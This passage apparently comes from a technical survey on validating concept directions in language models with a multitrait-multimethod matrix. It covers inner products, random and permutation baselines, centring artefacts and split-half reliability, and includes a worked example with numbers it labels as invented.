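Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product by a principle. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change without the other, as with English versus French and male versus female ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations). Such concepts should be at right angles. An inner product with this property is a causal inner product. To find one, Park and colleagues assume that the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. This leads to a family of solutions, from which they use the simplest:

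⟨γ1, γ2⟩ = γ1ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ2

Here γ1 and γ2 are the directions for two concepts, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Park and colleagues say they have no principled reason to prefer this solution to the others in the family.

They tested it on 27 concepts in Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, computing each direction from pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Most pairs of directions were nearly at right angles. The exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as different verb forms or different pairs of languages. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) has since used the same inner product, treating values near zero as a sign that concepts are separable.

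Near-zero values are weak evidence of discriminant validity, however. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the orthogonality results in later work on categories and hierarchies of concepts are trivially true in spaces with many dimensions. Using the causal inner product is equivalent to whitening the word vectors, or transforming them so that all dimensions have the same variance and are uncorrelated. The paper finds that even random word vectors from an untrained model have the same geometry after whitening. A matrix of whitened cosines could therefore seem to have excellent discriminant validity for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. Park and colleagues also studied only the vocabulary vectors, while researchers usually extract concept directions from intermediate layers.

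The causal inner product weights by the inverse of a covariance matrix, so the dimensions that vary most count least, whereas they count most in the score correlation. In the two-number example, weighting by Σ⁻¹ changes the result from nearly perfect agreement to nearly perfect opposition.

| Weight | Comparison of (0.6, 0.8) with (0.6, −0.8) |
|---|---|
| None (cosine) | −0.28 |
| Σ (score correlation) | 0.97 |
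| Σ⁻¹ (the form of the causal inner product) | −0.99 |

### Probes and differences in means

The two weightings suit different kinds of vector. Suppose a researcher records the first coordinate of a network's activations in units ten times smaller, so its values become ten times larger. A difference in means of (1, 2) becomes (10, 2), because it is a difference between activations. A linear probe with weights (1, 2) becomes (0.1, 2), because its first weight must shrink to give the same scores. Yao and colleagues conclude that probes and differences in means are different mathematical objects, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. A cosine between them can be meaningful only after the researcher specifies an inner product.

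Weighting by Σ makes a comparison of two probes independent of the units of measurement, and weighting by Σ⁻¹ does the same for two differences in means. Multiplying a difference in means by Σ⁻¹ turns it into a probe that gives less weight to highly variable dimensions, which is essentially what linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, does. If w1 = Σ⁻¹v1 and w2 = Σ⁻¹v2, then w1ᵀΣw2 = v1ᵀΣ⁻¹v2, so the score correlation between the probes equals the Σ⁻¹-weighted cosine between the original differences.

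This helps explain why researchers recommend opposite corrections. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), which examines tests for bias in word embeddings, recommends whitening because high-variance dimensions dominate the cosine between two embeddings. Ying and colleagues instead give high-variance dimensions more weight, because a probe can have large weights on dimensions that hardly vary.

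The best entry for the matrix depends on how researchers will use the directions. A monitor based on a persona vector takes the dot product of an activation with the difference in means, without first multiplying by Σ⁻¹. For such monitors, the correlation between the scores as computed is the closest equivalent to Campbell and Fiske's entry. Researchers can estimate it easily, without computing Σ. Inverting Σ is harder because an estimate from 500 texts has no inverse if each activation has 3,584 numbers, so the researcher must add a correction that affects the result. Most published studies of concept directions report ordinary cosines, which are easy to compare across papers but can differ greatly from the correlations between scores, as the examples above show. It therefore makes sense to report both the cosines and the correlations.

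### What counts as a high value

Researchers often compare a cosine with the cosine between two random directions. Only the angle between the two matters, so we can assume one of them lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the other direction, a random vector of length 1. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. If d is 4,096, as in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) uses this baseline for three models, with values from 0.014 to 0.018.

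By this standard, a cosine of 0.1 between a sycophancy direction and a politeness direction is more than six standard deviations from zero. But the calculation assumes that all directions are equally likely, and directions extracted from a real network are not. They are combinations of activations, so they tend to lie along the dimensions in which activations vary most. If they varied evenly in only 100 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 1/√100 = 0.1, and a cosine of 0.1 would be unremarkable. When the variances λ1, λ2, ..., λd are unequal, the effective number of dimensions is approximately

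(λ1 + λ2 + ... + λd)² / (λ1² + λ2² + ... + λd²)

which equals d only if all the variances are the same.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extracted vectors for 500 concepts from Google's Gemma3-27B by asking the model to "Tell me about" each one and subtracting the average activation for 100 unrelated words. The vectors have 5,376 coordinates, so cosines between random directions would have a standard deviation of 0.014. The actual cosines averaged 0.032, with a standard deviation of 0.281, about 20 times as large. Random vectors would vary that much in a space of only about 13 dimensions. Some of the spread must reflect real similarities of meaning, since the concepts came from a limited number of semantic categories. Even so, a cosine of 0.2 between two of these vectors would be ordinary, although for random directions it would be about 15 standard deviations from zero.

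The random baseline is therefore too lenient, because almost any two real directions can pass it. A stricter baseline uses the same texts but randomly shuffles the sycophantic and non-sycophantic labels, computes the difference in means between the two mixed groups, and repeats this many times. These directions have no trait in common, so the cosines between them show how much agreement the uneven variance produces by itself. Score correlations need a similar baseline. In a space with 8,192 coordinates but an effective 100 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.011, while the correlation between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.1.

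### Questionnaires and benchmarks

Researchers who have applied the matrix to AI in other ways have chosen different substitutes for people. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 language models two questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, that measure the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). To create variation within a single model, they combined 50 short biographies with different wordings of the instructions and answer options, which made 1,250 simulated respondents. They correlated the model's scores on the two questionnaires across these respondents. This is close to correlating projection scores across texts, since both methods sample different inputs to one network.

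Google's Flan-PaLM 540B had an average correlation of 0.90 between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait, on average 0.51 higher than its correlations between different traits. Models without instruction training did far worse. PaLM 62B, for example, averaged 0.05 for the same trait and 0.29 for different traits. In both questionnaires, the model rates statements about itself, so even the best results show agreement between similar methods, which is closer to reliability than to validity on Campbell and Fiske's continuum.

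Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared methods that differ more, and correlated scores across models. The study used 300 questionnaire items about behaviours typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests, and identified five traits with reliabilities of at least 0.93. For the same traits, 151 people rated samples of the models' answers to ordinary prompts. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. Human ratings correlated at 0.51 with ratings by other language models, so unreliable raters alone don't explain the low figure. Even statements and multiple-choice scenarios about the same behaviours ranked the models in unrelated ways, with an average correlation of −0.07. With only 25 models, the correlations for individual traits are uncertain.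 The highest, 0.40 for verbosity, had a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.70.

The largest application is to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and correlated the resulting rankings. They excluded eight benchmarks, some because nearly all models scored alike and others because of formatting problems. Rankings often correlated as strongly between benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, as between benchmarks for the same capability. They often correlated weakly between benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias.

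Desai and colleagues also found a large effect of method. They classified some of the benchmarks as multiple choice, free response with exact matching, or free response graded by a language model, and estimated how much a shared format and a shared concept each contributed to the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept had no positive effect. One widely reported accuracy score for social bias correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Its questions describe ambiguous situations where the right answer is that there isn't enough information, so a model can fail through poor reasoning as well as prejudice.

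These benchmarks do not form a complete matrix, because nobody designed them to cover every concept in every format. The analysis also doesn't separate out general ability, which raises scores on most benchmarks and could explain some of the overlap between capabilities. The same problem arises for concept directions if many traits share an evaluative axis.

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a matrix for the outputs of language models in which the methods are changes to the prompt, such as paraphrasing or translation. The framework is conceptual and assigns nine existing metrics to traits and methods. No method appears under more than one trait, so the framework cannot currently show how much of the overlap between traits comes from a shared method.

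### Circuits

The application closest to concept directions comes from Mechanistic Validity, a website on standards of evidence for claims about circuits. A circuit is a set of a network's components, such as attention heads, that researchers believe carry out a task together. The website treats circuits as the traits and the procedures for discovering them as the methods. Each entry in its matrix is either a correlation between the importance scores that two procedures assign to the components or a Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If one procedure finds heads 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another finds heads 3, 4, 5 and 6, the Jaccard similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. For comparison, two random sets of 12 heads from a model with 144 would typically share one head, giving a similarity of about 0.04.

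The site gives a single ordering rule:

same circuit, different methods > different circuits, same method > different circuits, different methods

The first inequality is the demanding criterion that the teacher's ratings failed in Campbell and Fiske's example. The second is not one of their criteria and is questionable as a requirement, because the gap between the last two quantities reflects method variance. An ideal method would make them equal and so violate the inequality.

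Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* (2026), another page on the site, suggests that a Jaccard similarity above 0.6 is strong agreement and one below 0.3 is weak. It reports that two methods had a similarity of about 0.67 for a circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence, and about 0 for a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. Each value compares two methods on one circuit, so neither is evidence about discriminant validity.

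### Partial matrices for concept directions

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have filled every part of the matrix for concept directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* has a suitable design. It covers formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in two models, and extracts vectors both as differences in means and by principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. But it tests whether different vectors steer a model equally well, not whether each vector is specific to its trait. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares two extraction methods for honesty and compassion, and reports cosines between directions for the same trait. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues extracted vectors for eight concepts from pairs of texts and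 again from pairs of images, so the source of the examples serves as the method. Evidence for a complete matrix has to come from partial studies like these, most of which use cosines and no two of which used the same traits, models and texts.

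## Reading a complete matrix: a worked example

No published study has filled the whole matrix for concept directions, so the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a researcher extracts directions for sycophancy (S), evil (E) and hallucination (H) from one layer of a model, each as a difference in means. The three methods are different sources of examples. Method 1 uses instructions to show or avoid the trait, Method 2 uses stories whose characters do or don't show it, and Method 3 uses matched pairs of sentences. S2, for example, is the sycophancy direction from stories. The entries are ordinary cosines, with reliabilities in brackets and agreement between methods on the same trait in bold.

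| | S1 | E1 | H1 | S2 | E2 | H2 | S3 | E3 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | (0.82) | | | | | | | | |
| E1 | 0.68 | (0.81) | | | | | | | |
| H1 | 0.66 | 0.64 | (0.79) | | | | | | |
| S2 | **0.57** | 0.43 | 0.41 | (0.80) | | | | | |
| E2 | 0.42 | **0.58** | 0.39 | 0.67 | (0.81) | | | | |
| H2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | **0.53** | 0.63 | 0.65 | (0.78) | | | |
| S3 | **0.54** | 0.41 | 0.39 | **0.56** | 0.42 | 0.40 | (0.80) | | |
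| E3 | 0.42 | **0.55** | 0.38 | 0.43 | **0.56** | 0.39 | 0.66 | (0.80) | |
| H3 | 0.39 | 0.37 | **0.52** | 0.39 | 0.38 | **0.54** | 0.62 | 0.64 | (0.79) |

Nine vectors form 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, divided as in Campbell and Fiske's example. The 9 entries for the same trait measured by different methods average 0.55, the 9 for different traits measured by the same method average 0.65, and the 18 that differ in both trait and method average 0.40.

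The central test compares the first two averages, and this matrix fails it. The sycophancy direction from instructions has a cosine of 0.68 with the evil direction from instructions, but only 0.57 with the sycophancy direction from stories. All nine same-method entries are higher than all nine same-trait entries. The directions do contain some trait-specific information, because every same-trait entry is higher than every entry where both trait and method differ. But the source of the examples affects a direction more than the trait does.

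### Splitting each vector into parts

A simple model explains where the three averages come from. It treats every direction, scaled to length 1, as a sum of four parts:

v = a·g + b·t + c·m + d·e

Here g is an axis shared by all nine vectors, such as a general difference between good and bad behaviour. The three vectors for a trait share the trait part t, and the three vectors from a method share the method part m. The noise part e is different for each vector. Each part has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, so by Pythagoras' theorem a² + b² + c² + d² = 1, and each squared weight is that part's share of the vector's squared length.

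To find the cosine between S1 and S2, multiply the two sums term by term. Products of different parts are zero because the parts are at right angles. The two vectors have the same g and the same t, but different method parts and different noise, so only a² and b² remain. S1 and E1 have g and m in common, and S1 and E2 have only g. This gives

same trait, different methods = a² + b²

different traits, same method = a² + c²

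different traits, different methods = a²

The researcher can therefore find the weights by subtraction. In the matrix above, the shared axis accounts for 0.40 of each vector's squared length, the trait for 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15, the method for 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25, and noise for the remaining 0.20. The same calculation split the employee ratings into a general component, the aspect of performance and the rater. Schmitt and Stults cite a reanalysis that applied it to eleven studies of job performance and attributed an average of 30% of the variance in ratings to halo effects.

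A second set of invented weights gives a matrix that passes the central comparison comfortably.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared axis, a² | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Trait, b² | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Method, c² | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Noise, d² | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Same trait, different methods | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.40 | 0.50 |

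In Case 2, directions for the same trait agree at 0.80 across methods, far above the 0.55 for different traits within a method. Yet half of every vector is common to all three traits. The central comparison misses this because the shared axis contributes equally to both sides:

(a² + b²) − (a² + c²) = b² − c²

The comparison tests only whether the trait part is larger than the method part. If the vectors in Case 2 had the same trait and method parts but no shared axis, their averages would be 0.30, 0.05 and 0, and they would pass by the same margin of 0.25. The size of the shared axis appears only in the entries where both trait and method differ, so a study that omits those entries can't detect it.

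A large shared axis affects both scoring and steering. The sycophancy vector in Case 2 has a dot product of √0.50 ≈ 0.71 with the shared axis and √0.30 ≈ 0.55 with the part specific to sycophancy. A text that is one unit further along the shared axis, but no different on the trait-specific parts, scores 0.71 higher for sycophancy, evil and hallucination. In steering, each unit of the sycophancy vector added to an activation also raises its evil score by 0.55 if both vectors come from the same method.

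### Where the model can fail

In this model, the methods have nothing in common apart from the shared axis. Suppose that one language model wrote the instructions, the stories and the sentence pairs, and that its style gives any two method parts a cosine of 0.6. In Case 1, every cross-method entry rises by 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Same-trait agreement becomes 0.70, which exceeds the unchanged within-method overlap of 0.65, so the matrix now passes the central comparison although the trait part of each vector has not grown. The subtraction still gives the correct trait share, 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, but it overstates the shared axis at 0.55 and understates the method share at 0.10. If the traits themselves are related, the subtraction also overstates the shared axis, and it understates the trait share.

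Vectors can also share noise. If the sycophancy and evil vectors both subtract the average of the same neutral answers, any quirk of those answers enters both vectors. With equal numbers of trait and neutral answers that vary equally, about half the noise in each vector comes from the neutral answers. In Case 1, this would add about 0.10 to the overlap within a method, and the estimated method effect would include it.

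Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, measured an effect of this kind in Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. Kuli used recordings from ten speakers and computed directions for angry, happy, sad and surprised speech by subtracting the average activation on neutral recordings. The similarity between two emotions' directions was about a third lower when Kuli used five speakers for one emotion and the other five for the other than when all ten speakers contributed to both.

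Another assumption is that the shared axis has the same sign in every vector. Suppose the researcher in Case 2 adds a fourth trait, kindness, and its vector contains the good-versus-bad axis in reverse. Of the six pairs of traits, the three without kindness still have a cosine of 0.50 across methods, but the three with kindness have −0.50. The average is 0, as if there were no shared axis, so subtracting it gives a trait component of 0.80 instead of 0.30. The problem is obvious in the individual entries, which is a good reason to print the whole matrix and not only its averages. Reversing the kindness vector before averaging corrects the sign of the shared axis but also reverses the vector's method part, so it is better to define all the traits in the same direction before collecting the examples.

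Some extraction methods give a vector whose sign is arbitrary. Principal component analysis, for example, finds a line, and either direction along it can be called positive. This may be one reason why *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports cosines as low as −0.54 between its two vectors for the same trait, although a² + b² can never be negative.

The part labelled noise may also include real differences in how a method captures a particular trait. For example, stories might portray sycophancy mainly as flattery, while instructions produce mainly agreement. This trait-by-method interaction appears in only one vector, so it doesn't raise that vector's cosine with any other. But it should recur when the researcher repeats the extraction with new examples, so reliability can separate it from sampling noise. The reliabilities in the invented matrix average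 0.80, which equals a² + b² + c², so the remaining 0.20 is all sampling noise. If they had averaged 0.95, then 0.15 would have been interaction and 0.05 noise.

Finally, the model gives every vector the same weights, but real traits can differ widely. In Kuli's data, with different speakers on each side, two directions for anger had a cosine of 0.65, compared with 0.60 between anger and surprise. Two directions for happiness had a cosine of 0.60, compared with 0.59 between happiness and surprise. For sadness, the cosine between two directions was 0.58 higher than the highest cosine between sadness and another emotion. An average over all four emotions would describe none of them well, so it is worth doing the subtraction for each trait separately.

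### How certain the averages are

The 36 entries depend on one another because each vector appears in eight of them. An unusual set of examples for S1, for instance, would shift all eight of its entries. An ordinary significance test comparing the nine same-trait entries with the nine same-method entries assumes independence, so it would overstate the evidence.

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare brain responses to different stimuli, because all the distances that involve one stimulus depend on the same measurements. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) therefore resample whole stimuli rather than individual distances. They confirmed in simulations that this gives a good estimate of how much the results would vary with new stimuli.

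For concept directions, the natural unit to resample is the topic of a prompt. Suppose all three methods cover the same 50 topics, such as business plans and medical advice. The researcher draws 50 topics at random with replacement and takes every text on each topic drawn, for all the traits and methods. The researcher then recomputes the nine vectors, the 36 cosines and the difference between the same-trait and same-method averages from these texts. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much the difference depends on the choice of topics.

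Resampling should keep all the texts on a topic together. Sun and Zhang's 500 altruism prompts, for example, used only 50 questions, and ten answers to the same question are probably similar. Resampling the 500 answers one by one would treat them as independent and make the result look more certain than it is.

Resampling also adds roughly as much sampling noise as the original vectors already contain. In Case 1, noise makes up 0.20 of a vector's squared length of 1, so resampling would raise the squared length to about 1.20. If the noise in different vectors is independent, the typical same-trait cosine among the resamples would be 0.55/1.20 ≈ 0.46, well below the observed 0.55. The researcher should therefore use the resamples only to estimate the spread, and place the confidence interval around the observed difference.

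A researcher might want to generalize to new instructions as well as new topics, and so resample both. Schütt and colleagues show that doing this in the obvious way counts the measurement noise three times. Applied to topics and instructions, their correction is approximately

corrected variance = 2 × (variance from resampling topics + variance from resampling instructions) − variance from resampling both

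For example, if topics contribute a variance of 4, instructions 2 and noise 1, the correct total is 7. Resampling both topics and instructions gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, because it counts the noise three times. Resampling topics alone gives 5 and instructions alone gives 3, because each includes the noise once. Doubling the sum of these two results and subtracting 9 gives the correct total, 2 × (5 + 3) − 9 = 7. Neither procedure accounts for variation across new traits or methods, because the three traits and three methods were chosen deliberately, not sampled at random.

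A permutation test addresses the simpler question of whether the trait names matter at all. If they don't, S2, E2 and H2 are interchangeable, and shuffling their names should make no systematic difference to same-trait agreement. Three names can be ordered in 3! = 6 ways within each method. Only the matching between methods affects the result, so the researcher can keep Method 1 fixed and shuffle the names in the other two, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 arrangements. The p-value is the proportion of these arrangements in which the average same-trait cosine is at least as high as in the original.

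The original arrangement is one of the 36, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/36, or about 0.028. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the general formula (b + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of other arrangements and b is how many of them do at least as well as the original. They found that published genomics studies often got this wrong. The mistake is easy to make here too. About 28 of 1,000 random shuffles would reproduce the original arrangement, but a program that counted only shuffles with a higher average would leave them out and could report a p-value of 0.

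The invented matrix reaches the minimum of 1/36, because every other arrangement replaces some same-trait entries with lower ones. It still fails the central comparison. The test shows that b² is above zero, but it can't show that b² is larger than c², because the shuffles leave the overlap within each method unchanged. Evidence about the central comparison has to come from resampling topics.

The size of the matrix limits how low the p-value can go. Three traits and two methods allow only 6 arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.17. Four traits and three methods allow 24 × 24 = 576. Schmitt and Stults describe an alternative by Hubert and Baker that shuffles the trait and method labels together, which gives nine vectors 10,080 distinct arrangements. But its null hypothesis is that the matrix has no pattern by trait or by method, so a strong method effect alone contradicts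 it.

### Subtracting the mean vector

A researcher who finds a large shared axis may try to remove it by centring, which means subtracting the average of all the trait vectors from each one. Some studies centre as part of the extraction. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracts directions for six emotions from models that process both text and images, by taking the average activation for each emotion and subtracting the average over all six.

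Centring forces the vectors apart whatever they represent. Let u1, u2, ..., uk be the centred vectors for k traits. They add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well. Multiplying out that square gives

0 = (sum of the k squared lengths) + (sum of the k(k − 1) dot products between different vectors)

If every vector has length 1, the squared lengths add up to k, so the dot products must add up to −k. Their average is −k/(k(k − 1)) = −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three traits and −0.2 for six. The average cosine is the same for any other shared length, and approximately the same if the lengths are similar.

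Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, proved a version of this for psychological tests. Subtracting each person's average from their scores on m standardized tests makes every correlation between tests −1/(m − 1), whether the original scores were uncorrelated or all equally correlated. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves the identity for vectors in language models. An earlier version of that paper had treated an average cosine near −1/(k − 1) as a sign of learned structure, and Abrahao uses the identity to withdraw that evidence.

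Centring the vectors within each method makes the main comparison almost impossible to fail. In Case 1, centring the three vectors this way would remove the shared axis and the method part, leaving only the trait and the noise.

| | Case 1 before centring | Case 1 after centring |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.65 | −0.50 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.40 | −0.21 |

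After centring, same-trait agreement is b²/(b² + d²) = 0.15/0.35 ≈ 0.43, and centring alone makes the overlap within a method −0.50. The matrix, which failed by 0.10 before centring, now passes by 0.93. Even pure noise would pass, with an average same-trait agreement of 0 and an average overlap within a method of −0.50. Xing and colleagues found cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31 between text and image directions for the same emotion, but the average overlap between emotions from one source must be close to −0.2, so almost any positive agreement would look specific by comparison. Shuffling the trait names is still a fair test after centring because it uses only entries from different methods.

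A study of depression ratings shows the effect on a real matrix, though the matrix isn't built from vectors. *EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether conversations about depression contain enough evidence to rate each symptom. In one analysis, language models following five protocols judged whether each of nine symptoms could be assessed from a transcript. The symptoms are the traits, the protocols are the methods, and the 560 real or simulated participants correspond to the people in Campbell and Fiske's design.

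| | Pairs | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same symptom, different protocols | 90 | 0.738 | 0.620 |
| Different symptoms, same protocol | 180 | 0.309 | −0.069 |

The matrix passes the central comparison by 0.43 without centring. Subtracting each participant's average increases the margin to 0.69, although agreement on the same symptom falls. If the nine symptoms had equal variance and the centring took place within each protocol, the correlations between different symptoms would average −1/8 (−0.125) whatever the transcripts contained. The arithmetic of centring therefore explains most of the fall in this average from 0.309 to slightly below zero, and Xu and colleagues warn that centring changes the structure of the correlations. A newer panel of three language models showed the same pattern. Centring reduced the same-symptom correlation from 0.514 to 0.360 and the different-symptom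 correlation from 0.235 to −0.025.

The uncentred overlap is also informative. Some conversations cover many symptoms in detail and others hardly any, so if a participant's sleep can be assessed, their appetite is more likely to be assessable too. Different symptoms correlated at 0.51 in the Chinese transcripts and at only 0.05 in the English ones, a difference that centring hides.

Even the uncentred agreement may partly reflect biases that the language models share. When Xu and colleagues edited transcripts to add, remove or contradict evidence, the models in the newer panel gave the intended judgment in only 4% to 28% of cases, compared with 80% to 92% for human raters. They could not have found this from the correlations alone. Xu and colleagues also calculated that the five protocols carried about as much information as 1.4 independent raters, but they note that five accurate raters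 with independent errors would give nearly the same figure, because they would all be responding to the same transcripts.

Centring is more defensible for raw activations, which share a large component unrelated to any trait. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) clustered activations from Pythia-160m, a small language model, and found that centring reduced the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002. Taking a difference in means already subtracts that component. What the trait vectors still share may be an artefact or part of what the traits mean. Schmitt and Stults similarly argue that, in ratings of people, discarding a general factor makes discriminant validity look much better, and that whether this is legitimate depends on whether the factor is a bias or something real.

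In Kuli's speech model, the shared component was partly real. Kuli removed the direction most nearly common to the four emotion vectors, which changed the cosine between anger and happiness from 0.69 to −0.56, and then steered the model with what was left. With the original anger vector, a classifier gave the resulting speech an average probability of 0.18 of being angry. Removing half of the shared component raised this to 0.29, but removing all of it lowered the probability to 0.02, so the anger vector that looked most distinct from happiness no longer made the model sound angry.

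## Whether the same method gives the same direction twice

A low cosine similarity between two sycophancy directions can mean that the two methods captured different things, or only that each direction was estimated from too few examples. Researchers can't tell which without knowing how reliable each direction is.

An extracted direction is the one that unlimited examples would give, plus a sampling error. In two dimensions, these errors can push a pair of directions together as easily as apart. In thousands of dimensions, they nearly always push them apart, because independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, as *Principal component error in high-dimensional factor models* (2026) explains. *Sailing in high-dimensional spaces* (2024) proves that this can substantially bias angles computed from noisy high-dimensional data. If the error contributes nine times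 as much to each vector's squared length as everything else does, two directions for the same trait will have a cosine of about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Averaging over many such pairs will not correct this, because the average is also about 0.1.

### Split-half agreement

To measure reliability, a researcher randomly splits the examples into two halves, extracts a direction from each half and computes the cosine between the two directions. The average cosine over many random splits is the split-half agreement, r.

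Let s be the vector that unlimited examples would give, and e1 and e2 the errors in the two halves. The extracted vectors are v1 = s + e1 and v2 = s + e2, and their dot product is

v1·v2 = |s|² + s·e1 + s·e2 + e1·e2

The last three terms average zero and are usually small in a space with many dimensions. The squared length of each vector averages |s|² + |e|², where |e|² is the average squared length of an error. Dividing the dot product by the product of the lengths gives

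r ≈ |s|² / (|s|² + |e|²)

Split-half agreement is the squared length of the signal divided by the sum of the squared lengths of the signal and the noise. The signal here is whatever recurs in both halves, including the method part of the vector and any shared evaluative axis.

For a difference in means, Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, works out the noise energy. Suppose there are n examples with the trait and n without it, and each of the d coordinates has variance σ² within each group. Each half has n/2 examples of each kind, so every coordinate of its difference in means has an error variance of 2σ²/n + 2σ²/n = 4σ²/n. The total noise energy is 4dσ²/n. If δ is the true distance between the two group averages, the signal energy is δ² and

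r ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nδ²/(dσ²)

Varshney tested this on 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The formula predicted agreement between 0.978 and 0.994, depending on the layer, and the measured values were within 0.0008 of the predictions.

The noise therefore falls in proportion to the number of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove a similar result for linear probes and differences in means, and confirm it in experiments on images, text and tables. They held the examples of the concept fixed and varied only the random examples used for comparison. Collecting more comparison texts is easy, but it cannot remove the error from having only a few examples of the trait.

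The result also depends on the unit by which the researcher splits the data. As in resampling, all the answers to one question should stay together. Kuli's two directions for anger came from separate groups of speakers and had a cosine of only 0.65, despite 800 recordings of each emotion. More recordings of the same ten people would do little to raise the cosine.

### The ceiling on agreement between methods

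Split-half agreement describes directions from half the examples, while the rest of the matrix normally uses all of them. Doubling the sample halves the noise energy, so the reliability of the full-sample direction is |s|²/(|s|² + |e|²/2). In terms of r, this is

R = 2r / (1 + r)

Psychologists have used the Spearman-Brown formula since 1910 to predict the reliability of a test from the correlation r between its halves. For a sample k times as large as one half, the predicted reliability is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

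Now take directions for one trait from two methods, A and B, with independent errors. The errors leave the average dot product unchanged but lengthen both vectors, so

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(R_A × R_B)

The attenuation ceiling is the square root of the product of the two methods' reliabilities. It is the cosine to expect if the methods would agree perfectly given unlimited examples. Suppose the split-half values are 0.60 for Method A and 0.40 for Method B. The full-sample reliabilities are then 1.2/1.6 = 0.75 and 0.8/1.4 ≈ 0.57, and the ceiling is √(0.75 × 0.57) ≈ 0.65. An observed cosine of 0.40 therefore corresponds to a true cosine of about 0.40/0.65 ≈ 0.61, so the methods still differ, but much less than they appear to from the observed cosine.

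Unequal reliabilities can reverse the central comparison in the matrix. Suppose the full-sample reliability is 0.90 for the sycophancy and evil directions from instructions, but only 0.40 for the sycophancy direction from stories. The two sycophancy directions have a cosine of 0.42, and the two directions from instructions have a cosine of 0.54, so the method seems to matter more than the trait. The ceiling is √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.60 for the same-trait cosine and 0.90 for the same-method cosine. Dividing by these ceilings gives 0.70 for the same trait and 0.60 for the same method, so the matrix passes the comparison. The same correction works for score correlations if we weight every dot product in the derivation by the activation covariance Σ. However, the noise then has fewer effective dimensions, so the terms that average to zero are larger in any one sample.

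Split-half agreement is a ceiling on the cosine between two directions only if their errors are independent. Varshney extracted a direction for refusing harmful requests from a model and from copies compressed to 8-bit and 4-bit precision. The directions from the original and the 8-bit copy had a cosine of 0.9999, above the split-half agreement of about 0.98, because both came from the same prompts and so had nearly the same sampling error. The cosine between the original and the 4-bit copy was 0.9647, which would probably have passed for excellent agreement without the split-half figure. It was below the 4-bit copy's own split-half agreement of 0.9803 by more than twice the spread across splits, so Varshney concluded that compression had rotated the direction.

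The reliability estimate also depends on the order of the arithmetic. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), which deals with the same problem in neuroscience, describes the usual practice there as applying the Spearman-Brown formula to each split and then averaging. If two splits give correlations of 0.2 and 0.8, this produces 0.61, while averaging first produces 0.67. The gap is small when the splits agree but grows when reliability is poor.

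### Sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba

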